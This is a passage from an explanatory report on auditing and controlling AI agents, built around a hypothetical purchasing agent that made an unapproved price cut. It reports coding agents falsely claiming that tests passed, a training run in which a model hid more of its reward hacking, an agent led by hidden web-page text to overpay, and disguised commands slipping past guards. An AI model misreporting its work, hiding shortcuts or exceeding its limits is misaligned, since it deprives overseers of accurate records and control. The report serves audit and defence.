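The record must also show that the authorisation covered the specific arguments of the action. If the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the file, an independent record must show approval of that recipient and that file. One proposal to the IETF would create a signed record of the exact request before the software sends it and a second record of what it sent, so an approval of $9.50 could not pass as an approval of $9.20.

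A company can meet this condition without asking someone to approve each action separately. Zhao and colleagues allow one approval to cover a defined batch, partly because constant requests may encourage people to trust the machine and approve without thinking. In either case, the approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

The third condition is that the record must be complete as well as unaltered. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints protect only the entries that the agent's team submits, so they verify equally well whether an action never happened or happened and was not logged. For example, a manufacturer's unlogged email would not cause any of these checks to fail.

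The proofs assume that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. They also assume that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, that the audited team cannot alter those records, and that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. These assumptions are hard to meet, because colleagues share passwords and the same administrator may run both the agent and the mail gateway.

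Some of the results would hold even without the assumption that agents never invent actions. If agents could invent actions, more histories could have produced a given log, so a verdict that was undecidable would remain undecidable. Contradictions, however, may no longer hold. In the case of the unauthorised email, the gateway shows only an account that people may share, and only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. If that entry could be false, the violation is no longer proved.

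The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the method has not been tested. It also doesn't cover every kind of policy. For example, log fields can show that an email went to a particular address, but not whether its text disclosed someone's identity. Zhao and colleagues leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, so their verdicts are not audit opinions.

### Testing logs that the agent's software falsified

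In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a sealed log with an independent one on working software. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a second log kept outside the harness exposed the falsification each time.

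The hash chain's failure in those runs was predictable from logic alone, because the harness calculated the hashes over entries that were already false. The outside log's success is more informative, because the log could have missed things in practice.

The researchers placed this log, which they call a ledger, at two points that the harness could not avoid. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as every process that started and every file that changed. Fixed rules then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's log was a fabrication or a rewritten entry.

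Because the researchers had planted the 28 falsehoods themselves, they went on to harder tests. In the cleanest test, they fixed the rules before running three harnesses 84 times with a model from a different vendor. They then copied 66 of the logs and altered one item in each copy. The checks found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. In an earlier test on five log formats, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarm rate in that test is less certain because the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, but only one after the researchers extended the exceptions.

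The ledger also revealed an omission that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, the harness rejected them and prompted the model for one, but didn't log the model's reply or the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs in the 84-run test were missing replies, although the remaining entries were all true. If the manufacturer's harness had the same fault, it could have left the agent's first attempt at a price cut out of the log without any tampering.

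Careful reading would not have made up for the lack of a second log. Dai and colleagues gave three AI models one log at a time, and the models correctly identified what had gone wrong in the run in 74 to 91 per cent of cases. They were much worse at telling whether the log itself had been altered. The best model at this identified 49 per cent of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37 per cent of altered logs and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine ones.

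The experiment provides limited evidence about other kinds of agent. It covered five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, none lasting more than seven minutes, in a sandbox run by one operator. A purchasing agent, for example, does most of its work through other companies' systems. An outside ledger could show that the agent sent a price to the contract system, but the contract system's own history would be better evidence that the price changed.

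The ledger, which records model traffic and processes, can also fail to reveal false log entries. When a harness gave the model the same false information that it wrote in the log, that information entered the record of model traffic too. In the 11 runs where the harness had changed a failed software test to a pass, the record of processes revealed the change because the test program had reported a failure when it closed. A tool's final output may never go back to the model, so a change to its wording can go undetected in both records.

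An operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, the researchers compared it with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, which matched exactly. The manufacturer could make the same check only if its model provider still had copies of that night's calls.

During the 84 runs, the harness had no access to the ledger's database and no network connection except through the recording software. The manufacturer could get some of the same protection by having its IT department run the mail gateway and the approval log, though the supplier might still prefer records held by a third company.

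Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had logs designed to prevent overwriting, but the framework itself wrote them. The other 13 lacked even that. An AI model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another vendor gave the same classification for 15 of the 16. A company can add an outside log itself, so some users may have better records than their framework supplies.

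Standards for outside logs are at an early stage. The IETF's draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) would have each participant keep records, link them through shared information and optionally send them to an independent log. Another draft submitted to the IETF goes further, calling for evidence that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session on agent auditing at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting, where participants were still discussing the scope and charter of the work, according to the IETF agenda.

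### What a model writes about its own actions

A complete and accurate log can still contain false statements, because much of it is text that the model wrote, recorded word for word. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports of their work with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had read and searched files but run no tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to a shared repository, but the log contains no command that did this.

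Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is weak evidence of why the agent chose $9.20, because training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour.

While working on Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google found that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The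 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. We can't infer from one small run how often commercial models leave out their real reasons, and even at the end this model mentioned most of its shortcuts. But someone with a single log from the bracket night can't tell whether the reasoning in it gives the agent's real reasons. Even if that reasoning mentions only market prices, the 5 per cent limit may have influenced the choice of figure.

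The model's written account of its actions may still be useful as a lead. If the model wrote that a buyer's approval was necessary and then requested the change anyway, investigators would want to find out why no control stopped it. They could check the policy and the approval log without having to trust the model's account.

Some logs will contain no reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it from their recorder because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. Newer models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models.

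### Replaying a log and rerunning a model

Replaying a log means going through the stored inputs, outputs and tool results in order, without running the model again. An investigator can disconnect the same version of the harness from live systems, feed it the stored reply that requested $9.20, and check that it produces the command in the log. A different command would point to a missing setting, a fault or a false entry. If the stored material is accurate and complete, a replay shows what happened on the night.

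Rerunning the model means sending it the stored prompt again and getting a fresh answer. The answer may differ from the original because models usually choose their words partly at random, and the provider may have changed the model since. Dai and colleagues note that their agents' runs vary in this way, although other researchers can reproduce the analysis from the stored records. If the original log records a price of $9.20, a rerun that returns $9.60 doesn't prove the log wrong, nor does one that returns $9.20 prove it genuine.

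Reruns are better suited to showing how an agent tends to act. The manufacturer could give the agent the same instruction 200 times in a copy of its systems, where no email reaches a supplier and no order is real. If the agent cut the price by more than 5 per cent in 60 of those runs, the company would know that the problem was likely to recur. It could then remove one of the market prices from the prompt and see whether the large cuts became rarer. The result would be better evidence of what influences the agent than the agent's written reasoning, though it would not establish the cause of any one decision.

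A fair rerun needs the original model version, harness settings and tool definitions, and copies of everything the model read. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the manufacturer can still replay the night's events from its log, but it can no longer test how the same agent would have behaved under other conditions.

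## Applying internal controls to an agent's work

To prevent another unapproved price cut, the bracket manufacturer could start with the controls it already has for human buyers and ordinary purchasing software. Most of these also work for agents, but each depends on an assumption about people or software that may not be true of an agent.

### Guidance from COSO and the audit firms

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, applies the five components and 17 principles of the 2013 framework to generative AI. The guidance has no legal force. In *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the audit firm Deloitte recommends treating it as an extension of the framework, not a rulebook.

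COSO sorts AI systems by what they do, because product names change too quickly. It lists eight types of work: extracting data, transforming data, processing and reconciling transactions, carrying out multi-step tasks autonomously, forecasting and making judgements, monitoring, summarising information, and working alongside people in a chat. The bracket agent both processes transactions and carries out tasks autonomously, so two sets of suggested controls apply.

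For autonomous tasks, COSO suggests that a company name a steward for each workflow, simulate any change before it goes live, and have more than one person approve it. Staff should then check the results against policy and track how often people override the system. The evidence would include a rulebook, simulation results and records of approvals. Most of this advice concerns how the software routes work. In COSO's example, a wrong tag sent an audit file to a junior employee, which is quite different from an agent committing the company to a price.

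The advice on transactions is that the software should post one by itself only if its confidence is above a threshold the company has validated, and send everything else to a person. Those who configure the system should not also review its output, and staff should periodically redo some reconciliations by hand. Validation matters because, as COSO warns, generative AI can be confidently wrong.

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether management relies on the AI. Suppose an agent matches invoices to orders, and a manager approves the payments after seeing only the agent's output. COSO calls this reliance, and expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. The company should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee redoes all the matches, or a sample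 of them, management is not relying on the AI, and less evidence may be enough.

COSO suggests that companies may move from a single pass-or-fail standard to a set of tolerances for accuracy, data leaks and other measures, because the same system can give different outputs. It does not specify acceptable error rates.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) is shorter and consists largely of questions for management, such as who can create agents and how the company reviews model updates. It warns of unlisted agents, agents that pursue a task at the expense of accurate accounts, errors that pass from one agent to the next, faults that spread between systems, and the loss of separation of duties. An agent may accept another agent's wrong figure because its task does not include checking it.

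Audit firms have a commercial interest in this subject. KPMG and Deloitte sell audits and advice on controls, and one of the five people who wrote COSO's guidance works for EY, another large audit firm. Their advice is mostly conventional, which counts in its favour, but none of these documents includes a test of whether the recommended controls work on agents.

### Identities and permissions

Access controls rely on each login identifying one person or program, but companies often run several programs under a shared service account. KPMG warns that this can weaken the audit trail. If the purchasing agent shares an account with the invoicing software, the contract system's history will show that the account changed the bracket price, but not which program did it.

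The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. The purchasing agent needs to read contracts and place orders, but not to add suppliers or change their bank details. KPMG recommends treating agents like other users with powerful access and making sure people can shut them down. COSO also recommends periodic searches for AI tools that staff have set up without approval, since a company can't review the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about.

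Under least privilege, an agent can still misuse the permissions it needs. If a company writes the 5 per cent limit only into the agent's instructions, compliance depends on the model. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes keeping financial authority outside the model. The agent would submit a proposed payment or order, and separate software would approve or reject it. For the brackets, the contract system would enforce the limit regardless of the agent's instructions. The proposal would not replace compliance monitoring or internal audit, and software can enforce only rules that someone has specified precisely.

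### Separation of duties between agents

Separation of duties works with people partly because a buyer who wants to cheat has to persuade someone else to join in, and partly because two people tend to make different mistakes. The second protection is weaker when one agent reviews another that runs on the same model, because text that misleads the first may also mislead the second, even if they don't collude.

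Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering to show how much this matters. If each agent misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose a company receives 1,000 false invoices and each of two agents misses 10 per cent of them. If the agents' errors are uncorrelated, 10 invoices get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 55 do, and with a correlation of 1, the second agent catches nothing that the first missed. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of agents is less effective than two independent reviewers. These figures follow from the formula, but nobody has measured the correlation for purchasing agents.

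*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Using models from two developers therefore helps avoid shared mistakes, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a Claude model. Anthropic later added a manager agent built on the same model, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so many discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to the shared model, although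 it did not try a manager built on a different one. It found that making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewer models on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. A company choosing a reviewer agent should therefore measure how many errors it catches rather than assume that another vendor's model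 will be good enough.

Fixed software is a better reviewer than a second agent for checks that a company can reduce to rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the example of a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. A program performing a three-way match would catch it whichever model the purchasing agent used, if the program received accurate data. If the program and the agent read delivery records through the same faulty connection, both could miss the same problem.

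### A test of separated duties

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor runs it if the gate approves it, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log. Each approval applies only to the exact file that the gate examined and can be used only once.

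The tests assumed that the agent was hostile or controlled by an attacker. The table gives results for 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by disguising it, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual way.

| Set-up | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| The agent runs commands directly | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules check the text of each command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
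| All four roles, plus a sandbox in the operating system | 7.7% |

The sandbox limits which files any program can change, regardless of what the gate has allowed. Its large effect suggests that the manufacturer should enforce price limits in the contract system as well as in the agent's own software. However, the full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1 per cent). The sandbox caused all six refusals, mostly because its boundaries did not match the gate's rules, so better configuration might avoid some of them.

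Instructions alone did little to stop dangerous actions. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action, and they let through 94.7 per cent of the disguised attempts in a smaller sample. Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission because an agent might approve its own request, so an attentive human approver would have stopped some of these attempts. The models were also inconsistent, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

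Testing also exposed faults that design reviews had missed. In an early version, someone could replace a file after the gate had approved it, and two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. The same approval could also work more than once, so a purchasing agent could use a buyer's approval of one price cut to cut the price in another contract. Another fault made the gate automatically refuse some legitimate requests, which looked like strictness. The log lost 9.7 per cent of entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.3 per cent when eight did. Locking the log file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower.

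The 7.7 per cent figure comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attempts on the real sandbox, 7.6 per cent succeeded, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. The tests covered file and system commands on a single Windows computer, and involved no purchases or agents working together to evade the rules. The tests are good evidence that the design of each barrier matters, but the percentages may not apply to a purchasing department.

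### Approval limits and tired reviewers

Spending limits for employees usually apply to each transaction, which is reasonable when a person can place only a limited number of orders in a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Hidden text on a supplier's web page causes it to ignore a competing supplier, and it places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the agent would have stayed within its authority while spending 2 million rupees, about 333,000 more than the market price.

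The bracket manufacturer's limit has a similar gap. The agent could cut the price from $10.00 to $9.50 (exactly 5 per cent) and then to $9.20 (about another 3 per cent) without a buyer's approval for either cut. To close the gap, the limit should apply to the total change over a period, such as a quarter, and there should also be a daily spending cap.

Larger actions still go to a person, who may approve them out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran a controlled test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per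 cent after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so having them review its decisions would have added little. An automated reviewer from the agent's own developer can therefore be much better than a bored human, even if it shares some of the agent's blind spots. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an employee protecting real data. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

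People can approve carefully only if they can see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports, 31 of which involved requests that displayed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. A buyer needs to see the old and new prices, the quantity and the supplier, with a warning that the cut exceeds the limit. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions, although plans may simply need correction more often.

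Exception review, in which staff examine the cases that software has flagged, depends on the same limited attention. In a modelling exercise, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the system less safe. The threshold for flagging is also difficult to set because people disagree about what is risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately. The manufacturer could test its own reviewers by occasionally adding false requests that a careful buyer should reject and counting how many they catch.

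### Model updates as a change-management problem

Change management depends on the company knowing when its software changes. An agent's behaviour can change when the provider updates the model, even if nobody at the company has changed the prompt, tools or permissions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that such an update is not a change event inside the company, so the company's ordinary procedures will not detect it.

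Many companies reach a model through an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a new version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek had used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions of its model since May 2024. The paper examined nine providers using public information. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could fix in place, and only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently used. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one in its published safety evaluations.

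The manufacturer should therefore specify a fixed version and record it with every action. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a provider may still change the model or the software and hardware that run it. The paper describes a way to detect very small changes from outside by tracking the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Only some providers make these probabilities available.

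When a provider releases a new version of an agent's model, *Recursive Governance* would suspend the agent until it has passed its tests again. That is reasonable for an agent that commits money, but might be excessive for one that only drafts emails. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research that found silent updates often made existing prompts work less well and recommended regression testing, which means repeating the same tests after each change. Each test needs many runs because outputs vary. If the old version made an excessive price cut in 10 of 200 trial runs and the new one made one in 30 of 200, the manufacturer should not switch, even if the new model scores better on general benchmarks.

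An unannounced update also undermines an auditor's evidence, because a company using an alias would struggle to show that an automated control has not changed since the last test. COSO lists vendor changes among those that should trigger a new risk assessment before they affect operations, but a company can assess the risk in time only if the provider gives notice or keeps the old version available.

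### Reconciliation when outputs vary

Reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as orders and deliveries. It also works well for agents, provided that the agent isn't the only one doing the comparison. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated business in which some suppliers charged for a full order and delivered only part of it. In one episode, an agent running on GPT-5.5 sent 17 orders to such suppliers over the simulated year and never compared the warehouse stock with its orders. A comparison after the first delivery would have revealed the shortage.

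Agents can reconcile accounts, but their results vary from one attempt to the next. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions, and ran each task eight times. The best model met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria on average. One model got 21.5 per cent of the tasks entirely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6 per cent entirely right all eight times. Newer models have since replaced these and may well do better. A gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time would still matter for a control, because one correct reconciliation is poor evidence that the next will be correct.

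An auditor would therefore have to test many of an agent's invoice matches, as they would a clerk's. The manufacturer can avoid much of this testing by using fixed software to match invoices and the agent to investigate the differences the software finds.

### A control table for the bracket agent

The table brings these controls together for the manufacturer. The tests that attempt a forbidden action should run in a copy of its systems.

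| Risk | Control | Evidence | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can tell which agent changed a price | Each agent has its own login and only the permissions it needs | Register of agents; access list; contract history | Compare the register with active logins; try to change a supplier's bank details as the agent |
| The agent makes a large cut without approval, or in small steps | The contract system blocks cuts totalling more than 5% in a quarter until a buyer approves the exact price | Contract history; approval log that the purchasing team cannot edit | Attempt two cuts of 3%; match every large cut to an approval |
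| Many small orders add up to a large loss | Daily spending cap across all orders | Order book; history of the cap's settings | Attempt an order that breaches the cap; recalculate each day's total |
| A model update changes the agent's behaviour | Fixed model version; repeated trial runs before any switch | Version in each log entry; trial results and sign-off | Look for version changes that have no earlier sign-off |
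| The company pays for goods that never arrived | Fixed software matches order, delivery and invoice | The three documents; list of exceptions | Enter a short delivery; repeat the match for all invoices |
| Buyers approve requests out of habit | Few requests, each showing the price and quantity; occasional false requests | Buyers' decisions and response times | Count how many false requests buyers reject |

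### How many actions to test

Suppose the agent takes 200,000 actions a year, and an auditor tests a random sample of them and finds no exceptions. If the true exception rate is r, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for r gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the highest exception rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample.

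| Tests with no exceptions | Upper bound on the exception rate | Exceptions this allows in 200,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% | about 22,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 9,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 2,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | about 100 |

A clean sample of 60 cannot rule out 9,700 exceptions, though the real number may be far lower, or even zero. For some actions, a company would care about a single exception. The same formula applies to a clerk's work, but the agent performs so many more actions that the possible number of exceptions is much larger.

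Random samples are particularly likely to miss short bursts of errors. If the forty overpriced orders were the only exceptions among the 200,000 actions, a sample of 60 would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of including any of them. The bound also applies only to the period and system the auditor sampled. If the provider replaced the model in July, a clean sample from January to June would not support any conclusion about the second half of the year.

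Testing every action is better than testing a sample when a program can apply the rule to recorded data. The manufacturer could list every price cut above the limit and look for a matching approval, or recalculate the agent's spending for every day of the year. This avoids sampling error and lets the company find each action that broke the rule. The company should expect some false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 200,000 actions a year gives staff 2,000 cases to clear, or about eight every working day.

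A full test can still miss actions that never entered the records, and it can measure the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander report on a company that monitored public web pages for changes. Of 298 pages that changed, 294 stayed the same length, so a program that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change even though it checked every page. Similarly, a test that checks only whether an approval exists would pass a price cut that a tired buyer had approved without reading.

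Some rules, such as a ban on unauthorised promises to suppliers, also need human judgement. A person or a separately tested model has to read the emails, and if people can read only 60 of them, the 4.9 per cent bound applies again. The manufacturer would do better to have people read every email about a large contract and a sample of the rest.

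## Who can attest to controls over agents

The bracket manufacturer can run every test in its control table itself, but a supplier or a lender may want an outside opinion. Accountants already give formal opinions on subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions and data security, and in principle could give one on an agent's controls. But the reports that companies can most easily buy mostly cover other subjects.

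### What an attestation needs

The main international standard for attestation outside the audit of accounts is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has similar standards for US practitioners. An attestation needs a party responsible for the subject, suitable criteria for judging it, evidence the practitioner can obtain, a practitioner independent of the responsible party, and a stated level of assurance.

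The manufacturer's managers are responsible for the price limit, the approvals and the agent's permissions. They can't take responsibility for the model provider's controls over its updates, so the practitioner would have to leave those controls out of the opinion or rely on a separate report about the provider. The agent can't be the responsible party, because nobody can sue or discipline it for a false statement.

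Suitable criteria are harder to establish, because ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough for different practitioners to reach similar conclusions from the same facts. "A buyer approves the exact price before any cut above 5 per cent" would probably qualify, but "the agent negotiates sensibly" would not, since two competent practitioners could read the same emails and disagree.

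COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI fills part of the gap. According to Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner's *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, it gives minimum control expectations and sample measures for each type of AI work, but no acceptable error rates. There is also no agreed rule for how much testing a model update needs or how much of an agent's activity independent records must cover.

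A company may write its own criteria where none exist, if they are suitable and readers can see them. The reader then has to judge the criteria as well as the opinion. If the manufacturer's criteria allowed up to 2 per cent of large price cuts to go through without approval, it could receive a clean opinion even if 1.9 per cent did.

The practitioner can obtain evidence for the price limit if the purchasing team doesn't control the contract system's history or the approval log. Other evidence may be missing. If the harness never recorded the model version, the practitioner can't establish that the agent working in March was the one the company had tested in January, and would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Some companies may have few controls to examine. Steele and colleagues cite a figure of 21 per cent for the share of organisations with a mature governance model for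 autonomous agents.

A practitioner must not examine their own work. The article by Steele and colleagues includes a notice that independence rules may prevent their firm, Deloitte, from selling some of its advice on AI controls to its audit clients. If a firm designed the manufacturer's approval process, the manufacturer should get the opinion from a different firm.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state that the controls were effective. Limited assurance takes less work, and the practitioner states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the controls were ineffective. A company that advertises "independent assurance" may have obtained either level.

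The manufacturer could probably meet all five conditions today for one narrow claim, such as that a buyer approved every large price cut between January and March. It would have to commission a report specifically on that claim.

### The reports on offer

A customer or supplier is more likely to see one of these:

| Report | What the outsider examines | Period | What a reader may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
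| SOX audit of controls | Controls over financial reporting | The last day of the financial year | The controls gave reasonable assurance about the accounts on that date |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | A service provider's controls over security, and over up to four other subjects it chooses | Often 3 to 12 months | The controls worked over the period, apart from any failures that the auditor lists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks | The organisation has a working system for managing AI within the stated scope |
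| Outside evaluation of an AI laboratory | Whatever the laboratory and the evaluator agree | Whatever they agree | The evaluator has reached a judgement, possibly on evidence the reader can't see |

A SOX audit covers only controls that matter to the accounts. It may well reach an agent that posts entries to the ledger all year, but the auditor could give a clean opinion without knowing that the bracket agent exists.

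SOC 2 is an AICPA framework for companies that run services for others, such as cloud software firms. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period.

Suppose a vendor hosts the purchasing agent and has a clean Type 2 report on security alone. The manufacturer can conclude that the vendor controlled who could log in and who could change the software, but not that the agent respects a price limit. A report that also covered processing integrity would be more relevant to the price limit, because that category concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Even then, the auditor tests the controls that the vendor has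 described, which may not include any over the model's decisions.

The manufacturer should also look for two lists in the report. One gives the controls that customers must operate themselves, which might include the agent's spending limits. The other names suppliers whose controls the auditor left out, possibly including the model provider. The manufacturer's SOX auditor will probably want a SOC 1 report instead if the agent affects the company's accounts, because SOC 1 covers a vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting.

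ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside body issues the certification, whereas under SOX a company's own executives certify by signing statements. The body's auditors check that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and effects on people, and reviewed its own performance. An annex to the standard lists controls, including one on keeping event logs while an AI system is in use. An organisation may omit a control if it can justify doing so.

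The certificate is useful evidence that a company manages AI in an organised way, but it isn't an opinion on any one agent's actions. Two certified manufacturers could give their purchasing agents very different limits, and a certificate covering only a company's customer service software would not be evidence about its purchasing agents.

### Signing for decisions nobody can reconstruct

A listed company's executives have to certify its controls before any outsider gives an opinion on them. In a 2026 paper, Alex Li argues that AI agents weaken that certification. Li says Sections 302 and 404 of SOX assume that people design, operate and monitor controls, that a company can identify who operated each one, and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence. Li finds six gaps between these assumptions and the way agents work. The most important is that a chief executive may be certifying a process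 whose reasoning is hidden, varies from run to run and can't be reconstructed afterwards.

An executive relies on a finance director, who relies on a controller, who relies on the accountant who chose the figure and can defend it. If an agent chose the figure, the last person in this chain may have only the agent's output. Sampath (2026) describes an officer whose chain never reaches anyone able to account for the number. Compliance Week similarly argues that escalation works only if there is someone to question and hold responsible.

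Executives have long certified systems they don't understand. Few chief executives could explain the code in their accounting software or the mathematics behind a pension valuation, so they rely on tested controls, specialists and signed statements from subordinates. They can't directly observe a clerk's reasoning either. An auditor who repeats a three-way match checks whether the order, delivery and invoice agreed, and the clerk's reasons for approving the invoice hardly matter.

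The law is consistent with this reply, because the section 302 certification doesn't require the officers to reconstruct each decision. Auditors have similar latitude with accounting estimates. Under the PCAOB's AS 2501, an auditor can test the company's method, produce an independent estimate, or use evidence from later events. Only the first requires knowing how the company reached its figure.

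The reply is stronger when someone can check the agent's result. Suppose an agent estimates that the manufacturer owes $3 million for goods that arrived in December without an invoice. Nobody can reconstruct why it chose that figure, but most of the invoices will arrive before the accounts are published, and finance staff can add them up. Now suppose the agent estimates five years of warranty claims on a new product. The actual total will not be known before the accounts are published. A human estimator would be just as uncertain about the future, but could set out the assumptions, and a reviewer could change one and recalculate. If the agent produces only a total, a manager's signature provides no further evidence that the estimate is sound.

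The company could have the agent propose the assumptions, a specialist approve them and fixed software do the calculation. If it won't do that and the figure is material, management may have to report a material weakness.

Li's argument therefore applies to only some of the processes that involve agents, and the paper seems to have moved in this direction. Li wrote in the earlier version that the certifier "cannot meaningfully evaluate" such processes, and in the later one that the assurance "may be attenuated" when material reporting depends on them. The paper's examples of material weaknesses are hypothetical, so they don't show how often real companies have them.

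### METR's work inside Anthropic

AI laboratories have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. The most thorough recent case involves Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much faster the company's research had become and how much of the speedup was due to AI. On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report on the same subject.

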